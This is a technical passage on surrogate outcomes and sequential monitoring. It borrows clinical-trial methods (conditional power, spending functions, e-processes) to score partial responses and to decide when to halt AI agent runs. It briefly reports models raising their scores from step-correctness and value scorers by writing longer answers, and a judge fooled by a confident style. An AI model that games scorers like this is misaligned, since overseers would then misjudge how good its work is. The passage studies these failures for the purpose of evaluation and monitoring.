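### Rewarding an opening that marks good answers

The same failure can occur in text, with training as the treatment, an opening phrase as the surrogate and the final verdict as the outcome. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of answers from a strong and a weak model. The strong model succeeds 90% of the time and opens 80% of its answers with "Let's check each case." The weak model succeeds 30% of the time and opens 20% of its answers with the phrase. For both models, the phrase makes no difference to success.

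In the combined data, 78% of answers with the phrase succeed, compared with 42% of those without it, so the phrase predicts success. A developer then rewards the weak model for using the phrase until the model uses it every time.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model's use of the phrase | 20% | 100% |
| Weak model's success rate | 30% | 30% |
| Success of all answers with the phrase | 78% | 57% |
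| Success of all answers without it | 42% | 90% |

The weak model is no better, and the phrase now predicts failure, because only the strong model ever omits it. If the habit also leads the weak model to list cases it can't finish, its success rate might drop to 25%. That would be a surrogate paradox in the looser sense, which only requires the surrogate to be associated with the outcome. The phrase had predicted success, but success would have fallen as the phrase became more common.

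Unlike an extra heartbeat, which is measured separately from survival, a prefix is part of the response that a judge will read, so an insult in the first line counts against the response however it continues. The closest medical case that Prentice discusses is using deaths in the first two years as a surrogate for all deaths. Early deaths are part of the total, so the only remaining requirement is that death rates after two years don't depend on the treatment.

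For text, the equivalent requirement is that success from each prefix stays the same after the change to the model. This is guaranteed if the change affects only the opening. Suppose a search program picks the first 100 tokens and the original model, $\pi$, writes the rest. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = E[V^\pi(\text{prefix})],$$

so a higher average value at token 100 means a higher success rate. Training usually changes the whole model, including how it finishes. The requirement can then fail, and the old values may no longer predict the new results.

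Text has another advantage over medical data. Patients with few extra heartbeats may differ from other patients in many unmeasured ways. A language model continues from the prompt and the text so far, so it makes no difference whether the model wrote the prefix or someone pasted it in. For one prompt and one fixed model, the difference between the value of the prefix and the value of the prompt is therefore the real effect of starting that way. The false credit in the example arose because the data mixed two models and the score was based only on a phrase. Agents need an extra precaution because the files an agent has changed affect what happens next, and copying the transcript doesn't restore them.

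Because Bradley-Terry scores are on the logit scale, their average can rise even as the success rate falls. Suppose a model's prefixes all have a value of 0.6, which is a logit of 0.41. After a change to how the model begins its responses, half the prefixes have a value of 0.99 and half have a value of 0.1. The average logit rises to 1.20, but the success rate falls to 54.5%. The score still determines the chance of success exactly, so Prentice's fourth condition holds, but the second of the three conditions fails because the change made some prefixes worse.

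### Predicting the effect of a change

A developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model is better needs a score whose changes predict changes in the outcome. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, treats each change to an AI product as a separate trial and asks whether the change's effect on an automatic test predicts its effect on users. He proves that this property can hold without Prentice's condition, and vice versa.

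For example, prefix scores might fully account for success in each of 20 products, with higher scores meaning more success in ten and less in the other ten. Prentice's condition holds in every product, but we can't tell from a rise in the score whether a change helped. Conversely, suppose every change improves the openings of some responses and the endings of others, by equal amounts. The gain in the openings then predicts the total gain perfectly, although much of the benefit comes from the endings.

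Random grading errors only shrink the measured difference between two versions, but an automatic judge that favors one version's style can reverse it. Suppose 60% of the old version's answers are good and 55% of the new version's are. A judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones accepts 58% of the old version's answers. If the new version's confident style leads the judge to accept 30% of its bad answers, the judge accepts 63% of its answers overall, and the worse version appears better. Testing on more answers would make these percentages more precise but would not remove the bias.

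Schultzberg also tried the approach on 183 interventions from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of experiments with news headlines. Both effects were precisely measured, but the relationship between them was weak, and his decision rule sent every intervention to a live test.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* what a score for an agent's conduct adds when a developer already knows the visible result and the cost. They studied 1,255 complete runs in which agents wrote tests for known software bugs. The visible result was whether the test ran and failed on the faulty code. The hidden outcome was stricter because the test also had to pass with the real fix in place, pass again on a repeat, and still fail after an unrelated change. Only 16.6% of the runs met that standard.

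Language models then graded the agents' work without seeing the hidden outcome. The researchers measured predictions by AUC, the probability that a random success ranks above a random failure. Grades from four judge models with 4 to 14 billion parameters did not clearly improve predictions based on the visible result and cost. Grades from a 32-billion-parameter judge raised the AUC by 0.050, but by only 0.020 when the predictions also used simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how many tests it ran. So a score that predicts the outcome by itself may mostly repeat information available from simpler measurements. The judges saw complete runs, so the study doesn't show how much their grades could improve predictions made partway through a run.

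### Prefix gain

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, try to measure contribution directly. They define the *gain* of a prefix $p$ for a model $s$ as

$$g_s(p) = q_s(p) - q_s(\emptyset),$$

where $q_s(p)$ is the model's success rate when it continues from the prefix and $q_s(\emptyset)$ is its success rate from the problem alone. On the easy question, the restatement has a value of 0.9 and a gain of zero. On a hard problem, a prefix that raises the chance of success from 5% to 30% has a much lower value but a gain of 0.25. If the model that wrote the prefix also does the continuing, the gain is the sum of the advantages of all the steps so far.

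Zhou and colleagues instead measure how much a prefix helps other models. They collected 20,000 solutions to math problems from seven models and cut each one at six points between 10% and 90% of its length, leaving off the final answer. Six small "student" models then attempted each problem eight times from each prefix and eight times from scratch. The researchers rescaled each student's gains from the prefixes, averaged them across students and turned the results into 280,000 comparisons between prefixes for the same problem. Some comparisons were between neighboring points in one solution, and others were between prefixes of similar length from different solutions. The researchers then trained a reward model, the Prefix Utility Model (PUM), on these comparisons to predict which prefix helps the students more.

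The average gain rose with prefix length in solutions that ended correctly, but in those that ended wrongly it stayed close to the overall average at first and fell sharply only later. The early parts of failed solutions thus helped the students about as much as a typical prefix did, although a failure label would count against them.

A search test compared PUM with three other scorers. All four used the same base model. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, with 4 and 100 candidates at each stage.

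| What the scorer learned to predict | Qwen2.5-3B, 4 (%) | Qwen2.5-3B, 100 (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, 4 (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of each step | 66.4 | 69.2 | 43.2 | 23.0 |
| Value of the prefix | 65.6 | 66.0 | 42.8 | 53.0 |
| Outcome, through linked steps | 67.6 | 74.6 | 50.2 | 65.6 |
| Gain (PUM) | 71.8 | 78.0 | 57.4 | 73.6 |

With the step-correctness scorer, giving Llama more candidates cut its accuracy almost in half. A larger search finds more prefixes that the scorer overrates, so a scorer that works for choosing among four candidates can fail with a hundred.

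PUM also helped in reinforcement learning, where each segment of a response received a reward equal to the change in PUM's score. Adding this to the usual reward for correct answers raised average accuracy on a set of math tests from 55.2% to 58.1%. With PUM's rewards alone, accuracy was 57.2%. The step-correctness and value scorers, each used alone, reached 47.9% and 48.8%, after the model learned to get higher scores from them by writing longer answers.

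These results don't show that subtracting the success rate from scratch made the difference. Each comparison involves two prefixes for the same problem, so for a student whose gains have standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the difference in rescaled gain is

$$\frac{[q_s(p_1)-q_s(\emptyset)] - [q_s(p_2)-q_s(\emptyset)]}{\sigma_s} = \frac{q_s(p_1)-q_s(p_2)}{\sigma_s}.$$

The success rate from scratch cancels when two prefixes for the same problem are compared, so it affects only the weight $\sigma_s$. PUM therefore learns from nearly the same comparisons that the students' plain success rates would produce. Its lead over the value scorer more likely comes from other choices, such as using six students or discarding comparisons on which they disagreed. The cancellation also means that PUM can rank two prefixes for one problem, but its score doesn't show whether either helped.

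The gain also depends on the students. A hint about which method to use might raise a weak model's success rate from 10% to 50% and a strong one's from 95% to 97%. Zhou and colleagues found that the more two students differed in ability, the less overlap there was in which prefixes helped them. Giving the weaker students more weight made PUM better at choosing answers for a weak model, and giving the stronger students more weight made it better at choosing them for a strong one. The standard version still improved the choice among answers from a 32-billion-parameter model much stronger than any of the students, so some of what PUM learned did carry over.

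### Passing reasoning from one model to another

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, test this dependence in another way. They had three stronger models write out their reasoning, divided it into ten parts, and gave four weaker models increasingly long prefixes of it. The weaker models had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue reasoning first in the other.

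Given the complete reasoning, the weaker models nearly matched the stronger ones, with an average gap of 0.17 percentage points on AIME, a math competition, and 3.63 points on a set of logic puzzles. When a weaker model saw only a prefix of the reasoning on AIME and had to answer immediately, 94.5% of its first correct answers came only once the prefix contained the answer. When it could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before the answer appeared in the prefix. Both percentages cover cases in which the stronger model was right and the weaker one eventually was too.

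A developer who measured credit by making the model answer immediately after a given prefix would therefore give almost all of it to the sentence that states the result. If the developer let the model continue from the same prefix instead, much more credit would go to the reasoning that made the result reachable. The difference comes entirely from what the model is allowed to do after the prefix.

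On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the weaker models differed in accuracy before they had seen any of the reasoning, so a correct answer after a short prefix may reflect what the model already knew. The prefix would then have a high value but little gain. In a closer analysis of AIME, Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only cases in which the weaker model failed without a prefix and succeeded with one that didn't yet contain the answer. Of 494 such prefixes, 235 mainly supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or a division into cases, and 234 supplied concrete intermediate results. A language model assigned these categories, and the researchers agreed with it in 42 of the 50 cases they checked.

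## Interim-analysis rules and what they assume

A developer with a good forecast of the final verdict still needs a rule for when to act on it. Statisticians who monitor clinical trials have such rules, with proofs of how often the rules lead to a wrong decision. The proofs depend on how evidence builds up in a trial, and evidence builds up differently over a response or an agent's run.

### How an early result relates to the final one

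Suppose a trial compares a new blood pressure drug with a placebo. Statisticians summarize the result with a *Z-score*, the observed benefit divided by its standard error. If the drug does nothing, Z varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A final Z above 1.96 counts as evidence of a benefit, and a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of exceeding that threshold.

In *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006) measure *information* as the inverse of the variance of the estimated benefit. Information grows in proportion to the number of patients evaluated in this trial, and roughly with the number of deaths in a survival trial. The information fraction $t$ is the share of information collected so far.

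To see how an interim Z-score relates to the final one, pair each treated patient with an untreated one and let $X_i$ be the difference within pair $i$, scaled to have variance 1. After $n$ of the planned $N$ pairs,

$$Z_n = \frac{X_1 + \cdots + X_n}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The later pairs are independent of the earlier ones, a property that statisticians call *independent increments*. The interim total and the final total therefore vary together only because both contain the first $n$ pairs, so their covariance is $n$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

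$$\text{corr}(Z_n, Z_N) = \frac{n}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{N}} = \sqrt{t}.$$

The correlation is already 0.5 when a quarter of the information is in, but it doesn't reach 0.8 until 64% is in.

### Conditional power

*Conditional power* is the probability that the final test will be positive, given the data so far and an assumption about the rest. Proschan and colleagues calculate it from a running total, $B = \sqrt{t}\,Z$, which starts at 0 and equals the final Z-score when $t$ reaches 1. The remaining patients add an amount that varies around $\theta(1-t)$ with variance $1-t$, where $\theta$ is the average final Z-score under the assumed effect. The chance of finishing above 1.96 is therefore

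$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.96 - B - \theta(1-t)}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$.

Suppose the trial is half finished and Z is 1.0, so $B$ is 0.71. The forecast depends heavily on the assumption:

- If the drug has no effect, $\theta$ is 0 and conditional power is 4%.
- If the current trend continues, $\theta$ is $0.71/0.5 = 1.41$. The expected final Z-score is also 1.41, and conditional power is 22%.
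- If the drug works as well as the organizers hoped when they designed the trial for 90% power, $\theta$ is 3.24 and conditional power is 70%.

Statisticians can also average over the possible effects, weighting each by its probability given the data and their earlier beliefs. This average, called the *predictive power*, is 29% here if they start with no preference for any effect. It is higher than 22% because the drug may be better than it has looked so far.

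An optimistic assumption can dominate an early forecast. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, where two heart drugs raised mortality, an early analysis found events in 19 of 571 patients on the drugs and only 3 of 576 on placebo (Z = −3.47). Yet Proschan and colleagues calculate that conditional power was still 78% if the drugs cut the event rate by 30%, because only 22 of the expected 425 events had occurred. A committee that waited for low conditional power would have continued a harmful treatment.

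### Why repeated looks raise the error rate

Suppose a committee tests the data five times, at equal intervals, and declares an effect whenever Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the drug does nothing, each test alone has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring an effect, but the chance over the whole trial is 14.2%, according to Proschan and colleagues. One extreme result is enough to declare an effect, so a lucky streak counts even if later patients would have cancelled it out.

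Five independent tests would produce at least one error $1 - 0.95^5 = 22.6\%$ of the time. The rate is lower here because the tests share data, so their errors tend to coincide. It can still come close to 22.6% if each look includes many times as much data as the one before, since the earlier data then hardly affect the later result.

The error rate rises with more looks, reaching 19.3% with ten and 53.1% with 1,000. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with a similar figure for ten looks, nearly 20%. A committee that watched continuously from the first patient would be certain to declare an effect eventually, even if there were none. A monitor that scores every token of a long response could easily make a thousand checks, but its error rate would match these figures only if its scores behaved like trial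 data.

### Thresholds that allow for repeated looks

The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. Pocock's method uses the same Z-score threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's method uses the same threshold for the running total $B$, which makes the Z-score threshold very high at first and close to the ordinary 1.96 at the end. Both methods require the organizers to fix the number of looks in advance and space them evenly.

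Real committees don't always keep to such a schedule. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which gave 3,837 patients either propranolol or a placebo. Its board planned seven analyses with O'Brien-Fleming thresholds. At the sixth, Z was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and after considerable discussion the board stopped the trial almost a year early. But the board had met on calendar dates, with unequal numbers of deaths between meetings, and critics asked how an extra meeting would have changed the thresholds.

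Lan and DeMets answered with a *spending function*. The organizers choose in advance how much of the permitted error the trial may use by each information fraction, and statisticians calculate each threshold when the look takes place. For a total error rate $\alpha$ in one direction, two common choices are

$$\alpha_{\text{OF}}(t) = 2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right], \qquad \alpha_{\text{P}}(t) = \alpha \ln(1 + (e-1)t),$$

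where $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the Z-score that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$. The first imitates O'Brien-Fleming and the second imitates Pocock. If the total is 2.5%, the first has used only 0.15 percentage points by the halfway mark, and the second has used 1.55.

The table gives Z-score thresholds from Proschan and colleagues. The first two rules allow a 5% error rate across both directions, and the last two allow 2.5% in one direction, which gives almost the same thresholds.

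| Information so far | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock, five looks | 2.413 | 2.413 | – | 2.413 | 2.413 | 2.413 |
| O'Brien-Fleming, five looks | 4.562 | 3.226 | – | 2.634 | 2.281 | 2.040 |
| Lan-DeMets, Pocock type, three looks | 2.438 | – | 2.333 | – | – | 2.225 |
| Lan-DeMets, O'Brien-Fleming type, three looks | 4.877 | – | 2.963 | – | – | 1.969 |

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end then needs a Z-score of 2.413 instead of 1.96. To keep 90% power with five looks, a trial using Pocock's rule needs 21% more patients than one without interim tests, while a trial using O'Brien-Fleming needs only 3% more.

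A threshold that falls too steeply can lead to absurd decisions. An older rule requires a Z-score of 3 at every interim look and 1.96 at the end. Suppose Z is 2.8 at the fourth of five looks, so the trial continues. The last fifth of the patients then do worse on the drug than on placebo, and their data alone give a Z-score of −1. The final Z-score is $\sqrt{0.8} \times 2.8 - \sqrt{0.2} \times 1 = 2.06$, which exceeds 1.96, so the trial declares success even though the evidence for the drug has weakened. O'Brien-Fleming thresholds rule this out because results favoring placebo lower the running total, while the threshold for that total stays the same.

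Spending functions also keep the error rate fairly close to its intended level when the timing of the looks depends on the results. For example, a committee might meet more often when the Z-score is close to the threshold. Lan and DeMets simulated doubling the number of later looks in such cases and found almost no change in the error rate. Proschan and two colleagues deliberately tried to choose the worst times and could raise the rate by only about a tenth of its value.

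### Stopping when the answer is nearly certain

A common futility rule is to stop a trial when conditional power under the planned effect falls below 10% to 15%. Proschan and colleagues apply it to a trial of two diets after about three-quarters of the information had been collected. Conditional power was 10% under the original assumptions, 3% after allowing for more variation in patients' results than expected, and 0.6% if the trend continued.

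A trial with low conditional power may still be worth finishing. If the complete trial would be precise enough to rule out the benefit its organizers had hoped for, it could show, for example, that a popular diet doesn't work. An agent's failed run seldom has this kind of value, except perhaps as training data, so the case for halting it is simpler.

*Stochastically curtailed tests in long-term clinical trials* (Lan, Simon and Halperin, 1982) proposed stopping a trial in either direction once the data make the final result likely enough. A trial stops for success when conditional power, calculated assuming no treatment effect, reaches a level $\gamma$. SAS's software guide, *The SEQTEST Procedure*, recommends a $\gamma$ of 0.8 or 0.9. If the final test alone has a false positive rate of $\alpha$, the rate with early stopping is at most $\alpha/\gamma$, however many interim looks there are.

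In 10,000 trials of useless treatments, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive at the end, about 250 would end positive if all ran to completion. Suppose instead that the trials can stop early with $\gamma = 0.8$, and that $K$ of them declare success, early or at the end. At least 80% of those $K$ would have ended positive if run to completion, because that is what a conditional power of 0.8 means. So $0.8K$ can't exceed 250, and $K$ can't exceed about 312, or 3.1% of the trials.

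The actual rate is usually lower than the bound. With five evenly spaced looks, it is 2.6% for $\gamma = 0.8$ and 3.1% for $\gamma = 0.5$, where the bound is 5%. But early stopping becomes rare, since a trial one-fifth complete needs a Z-score of 6.06 to reach a conditional power of 0.8.

The same argument applies to stopping for futility. Suppose a trial would miss a real effect with probability $\beta$, and stops when conditional power under that effect falls below $\epsilon$. The probability of missing the effect then rises to at most $\beta/(1-\epsilon)$. With $\beta = 10\%$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, power falls from 90% to 88.9% at worst.

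### What carries over to a single run

The counting argument requires only that the conditional probabilities be correct at every look. It doesn't require a normal distribution or independent increments. The true value of a prefix is a correct conditional probability, so the bound also applies to responses and agent runs.

Suppose an agent succeeds in half of 10,000 runs, and a monitor that has the exact value of every prefix halts a run when the value falls below 0.2. Without the monitor, 5,000 runs would fail. At least 80% of the runs that are halted or fail at the end would have failed anyway, so there are at most 5,000/0.8 = 6,250 such runs. The monitor therefore halts at most 1,250 of the 5,000 runs that would have succeeded, a false alarm rate of 25%. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the same threshold limits the false alarm rate to 2.8%. The threshold gives little protection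 against false alarms for an agent that succeeds 25% of the time, because the limit is then 75%.

A threshold of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean a 20% false alarm rate. These limits also don't apply to a monitor whose predictions are wrong. Learned scores often overestimate the chance of success, and even a small bias can matter when the monitor acts on the lowest score among hundreds of checks.

The thresholds in the table are harder to transfer. A trial estimates one fixed quantity, the effect of the treatment, and with enough patients almost all the uncertainty about it disappears. A prefix is the beginning of a single run, and its ending is still random. If the prefix's value is 0.3, a developer can estimate that number very precisely by sampling thousands of endings, but the next ending will still have a 30% chance of success. The monitor can't discover whether the run will succeed before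 it ends, because that hasn't been determined yet.

Text that is twice as long doesn't necessarily hold twice the information. Proschan and colleagues imagine a trial that follows only two patients on each treatment but measures each one a huge number of times. Statisticians would learn a great deal about those four people but very little about patients in general. A long response is like one of these patients, because its thousands of tokens are still one attempt at one task.

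Trials also derive all their thresholds from the distribution of the Z-score at every look when the treatment has no effect, which is known from theory. No theory gives the distribution of a monitor's scores on runs that will succeed, so developers have to measure it on finished runs or use other sequential tests, such as those built on *e-processes*, which control errors under different assumptions.

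Another problem is that the information fraction depends on the total length of a run, which nobody knows in advance. Trials sometimes have the same problem when the number of deaths is hard to predict. Proschan and colleagues describe spending the permitted error according to the share of calendar time that has passed. The correlation between two looks depends only on the ratio of their information, so the unknown total cancels out. For an agent, the share of the step limit used could replace the share of calendar time, but the ratio of two step counts equals the ratio of their information only if every step contributes the same amount.

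The developer has one advantage over the trial's statisticians. Conditional power depends on an effect that nobody knows, which is why forecasts for the half-finished trial above ranged from 4% to 70%. The value of a prefix depends instead on the continuation policy, which the developer can run as often as the budget allows.

### Benchmarks as trials

Testing a model on many separate tasks is much closer to a clinical trial. Each finished task corresponds to a patient, and the model's average score to the effect. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) apply Pocock's method to 206 models that answer questions about images. Stopping once the margin of error reached 2.5 points saved 80% of the work of running the full benchmark. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually found a significant difference with at least 60% of the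 examples unused. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark.

The guarantee requires independent examples, a roughly normal test statistic and a number of interim analyses chosen in advance. Arviv and colleagues also compared many pairs of models without correcting for the number of comparisons. A difference measured when it first becomes significant tends to be an overestimate.

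The order of the tasks also matters, because the first ones may come from an unrepresentative part of the benchmark. In *ParEvalLayer*, Huang and Shen (2026) replayed completed agent benchmarks as if they had stopped early, using a rule that required examples from every group of tasks. On three benchmarks, 15% to 25% of the tasks were enough to decide which of two agents was better, but SWE-bench Verified required 90%.

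### Rejecting reasoning steps early

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) applies the $\sqrt{t}$ formula within a single response. The paper modifies a search in which a process reward model scores the candidates for each step of a math solution and the best quarter are kept. The modified search scores each candidate after its first $\tau$ tokens and finishes only the best quarter.

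To choose $\tau$, they treat the score of a step with $L$ tokens as a sum of independent contributions, one per token, all with the same variance. The derivation for clinical trials then gives a correlation of $\sqrt{\tau/L}$ between the early score and the full step's score. They report that the measured correlation follows this curve, exceeding 0.78 at 32 tokens and 0.9 at 64.

But no single step length fits both figures. A correlation of 0.78 at 32 tokens implies steps of about 53 tokens, which would end before the 64th token. Steps of 79 tokens would give 0.9 at 64 tokens but only 0.64 at 32. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.71 halfway through a step, while the fits that Cheshmi and colleagues report for two reward models correspond to correlations of 0.79 and 0.85 at that point.

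One likely reason is that some candidates are better than others throughout. A good first half then makes a good second half more likely, so the increments are no longer independent across candidates. If these lasting differences account for half the variance in the final scores, the correlation at the halfway point rises from 0.71 to 0.82. This helps early rejection, but it means the formula understates how well an early score predicts the later one.

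Even with a high correlation between the two scores, many pairs end up in the wrong order. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, about 22% of pairs are misordered at a correlation of 0.78 and about 14% at 0.9.

This correlation, like the one Quamar and colleagues measured, compares a reward model with itself, and only within a single step, so it is not evidence that the final answer will be correct. If the early and complete scores correlate at 0.9, and the complete score correlates with correctness at 0.5, the early score's correlation with correctness could be anything from 0.07 to 0.83.

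#### The error bound

Cheshmi and colleagues also give a bound on the probability of rejecting the best of $N$ candidates:

$$P(\text{best candidate rejected}) \le (N-1)\, e^{-\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best candidate's expected early score and any other candidate's, and $\sigma$ measures the noise. The bound assumes that the noise is independent across candidates and rarely extreme. It also assumes that the expected early scores are in the same order as the expected final ones, so the best candidate is already ahead on average, which is much of what a developer would want to establish.

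The gap also has to be large. With four candidates, the bound drops to 5% only when $\Delta$ is about 4 times $\sigma$, and with 64 candidates, $\Delta$ must be 5.3 times $\sigma$. Cheshmi and colleagues advise checking that the gap comfortably exceeds the noise, but when the gap is twice the noise, the bound for four candidates is $3e^{-1} = 1.10$, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With many candidates, the runner-up is also likely to be close to the best, which makes $\Delta$ small.

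The prefix length $\tau$ doesn't appear in the bound. The paper's claim that the risk falls exponentially with length holds only if $\Delta^2/\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to $\tau$. This ratio does so if every token widens the gap by the same average amount and adds independent noise.

#### Savings and accuracy

Cheshmi and colleagues report using 1.4 to 9 times less computation without losing accuracy when the reward model has 7 billion parameters. Their detailed results are more mixed. The next table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with that reward model.

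| Language model | Candidates | Complete steps (%) | Reject after 32 tokens (%) | After 64 (%) | After 128 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 46.2 | 39.6 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 51.4 | 47.2 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 51.7 | 45.9 | 53.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 59.3 | 66.1 |

Rejecting after 32 tokens lowered accuracy in all four cases, despite the correlation of 0.78. With Llama and four candidates, rejecting after 64 tokens cut computation by a factor of 3.4 but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. With 64 candidates, accuracy barely changed, but computation fell by only 9%.

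Qwen did better with early rejection after 64 or 128 tokens than with complete steps. If the score of a complete step were the best available guide to a correct answer, an early estimate of that score shouldn't improve the search. So a developer who tunes $\tau$ to maximize agreement with the complete score may be optimizing the wrong measure, and accuracy on finished problems is the better test.

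### When one late token decides the outcome

Cheshmi and colleagues warn that early rejection may discard the best candidate when quality becomes clear only late in the response, as in code that requires backtracking. Even in mathematics, a response's success can depend on its last few tokens. Suppose that after 99 of 100 tokens, half of the responses to a question have a value of 0.7 and the other half 0.3. The last token is the answer, and it determines whether each response succeeds.

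If the token count measured information, $t$ would be 0.99 and the correlation with the outcome would be 0.995. Conditional power calculated with that $t$ would be close to 0 or 1 for most responses, but the correct forecasts are 0.7 and 0.3.

The increments aren't independent either. The last token adds 0.3 or subtracts 0.7 if the current value is 0.7, and adds 0.7 or subtracts 0.3 if it is 0.3. The average change is zero in both cases, as it must be for correct forecasts, but the possible changes depend on the text so far. In a trial with independent increments, results from the first half of the patients don't help predict the chance variation in the second half.

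Part of the formula survives. Because changes in the true value average zero whatever came before, the value $V$ of a prefix and the final reward $R$ satisfy

$$\text{corr}(V, R) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(R)}}.$$

This has the same form as $\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is now the share of the variance in outcomes that the prefix explains. In the example, the variance is 0.04 for the values and 0.25 for the outcomes, so $t$ is 0.16 and the correlation is 0.4. A forecaster therefore has only 16% of the information, even though the response is 99% written.

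A developer can estimate this version of $t$ from finished responses and sampled endings, but setting group-sequential thresholds also requires the joint distribution of the scores at all the looks. DeMets and Lan note that without independent increments, the calculation is more complicated and statisticians sometimes have to use simulation.

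## Sequential tests that limit wrongly halted runs

Clinical-trial thresholds depend on how the scores at different checks vary together, which is hard to work out for text. Another family of tests avoids this problem and lets a monitor check a run after every step, however long the run lasts, while keeping the chance of a false alarm within a limit the developer sets in advance.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains these tests as bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets repeatedly against a hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. No strategy makes money on average at fair odds, so a gambler who becomes rich has evidence that the hypothesis is false.

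### Betting against success

A monitor tests the hypothesis that the run will succeed. Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed, and a *verifier*, a model that scores the run so far, gives a reading of "high" or "low" after each step. Suppose also that 20% of readings are low in successful runs and 80% are low in failing runs, and that the readings are independent given the run's outcome.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much better failure explains the scores so far than success does:

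$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}.$$

A low reading is four times as common in failing runs, so it multiplies the ratio by 4, and a high reading divides it by 4. Over the readings low, low, high, low, low, the ratio goes from 1 to 4, 16, 4, 16 and then 64.

Among successful runs, the average next value of the ratio is 0.2 × 4M + 0.8 × M/4 = M, its current value. The ratio is therefore a *test martingale*, a process that starts at 1, never becomes negative and, if the hypothesis is true, has an average next value equal to its current one. The same holds when the scores depend on each other, as long as the two probabilities describe the whole sequence correctly. The values of prefixes are also a martingale, but across all runs rather than only successful ones.

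*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often a test martingale becomes large. If the hypothesis is true, then

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any step } t) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $1/\alpha$ dollars, which happens with probability $q$. The gambler's average wealth is then at least $q/\alpha$. Because the bets are fair, that average can't exceed the one dollar the gambler started with, so $q$ is at most $\alpha$.

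For a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor should therefore halt a run when the ratio reaches 20. In the example, this takes three more low readings than high ones. Within ten steps, 93% of failing runs reach that point, compared with only 1.5% of successful ones. The false alarm rate is well below 5% because the ratio jumps from 16 to 64 instead of stopping at 20. Ramdas and colleagues note that such overshoot is usually minor, but it matters here because each reading changes the ratio a lot.

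An *e-process* extends the idea to a hypothesis that allows many distributions. For example, successful runs may produce different patterns of scores on easy and hard tasks, and the monitor may not know which kind it is watching. An e-process is never negative, and its average value when the test stops is at most 1 under every distribution the hypothesis allows, whatever the stopping rule. One can be built by placing a separate bet against each distribution and reporting the smallest resulting wealth. Ville's inequality still applies. Ramdas and Wang (2024) note in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that the mathematics is most of a century old, although the term "e-process" dates only from around 2020.

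### From a chance of success to a false alarm rate

Many monitors output a probability of success instead of a likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule connects the two. If $s$ is the agent's overall success rate and $V$ is the probability of success given everything the monitor has seen so far, then

$$M = \frac{1-V}{V} \cdot \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Halting a run when $V$ falls to $c$ is therefore the same as halting it when $M$ rises to a fixed level, and Ville's inequality gives

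$$\text{false alarm rate} \le \frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-s}{s}.$$

With $c = 0.2$ and $s = 0.5$, the limit is (0.2/0.8) × (0.5/0.5) = 25%, which matches the earlier count of 10,000 runs. The limit differs from 20% because $V$ gives the share of halted runs that would have succeeded, while the false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that the monitor halts.

The false alarm rate can reach 25%. Suppose every run starts with a value of 0.5 and moves at the first step to either 0.2 or 1. For the average to stay at 0.5, 62.5% of runs must drop to 0.2. A fifth of those, or 12.5% of all runs, would have succeeded, which is a quarter of all successes. If the lower value were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the rate would be 5.3%.

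A developer who wants a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ can solve for the threshold:

$$c = \frac{\alpha s}{\alpha s + 1 - s}.$$

For a 5% limit, the monitor should halt a run when its probability of success falls to 31% if the agent succeeds on 90% of runs, 4.8% if it succeeds on 50%, and 0.6% if it succeeds on 10%.

### Why calibrated scores can still cause false alarms

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of what happens when a developer ignores the overall success rate. A verifier gives 99% of runs a score of 0.005 and the other 1% a score of 0.5, and both scores are accurate probabilities of success. The developer halts every run that scores below 0.01, hoping for a false alarm rate of 1%. But successes are so rare that about half of the runs that would have succeeded are in the low-scoring group, and the monitor halts them.

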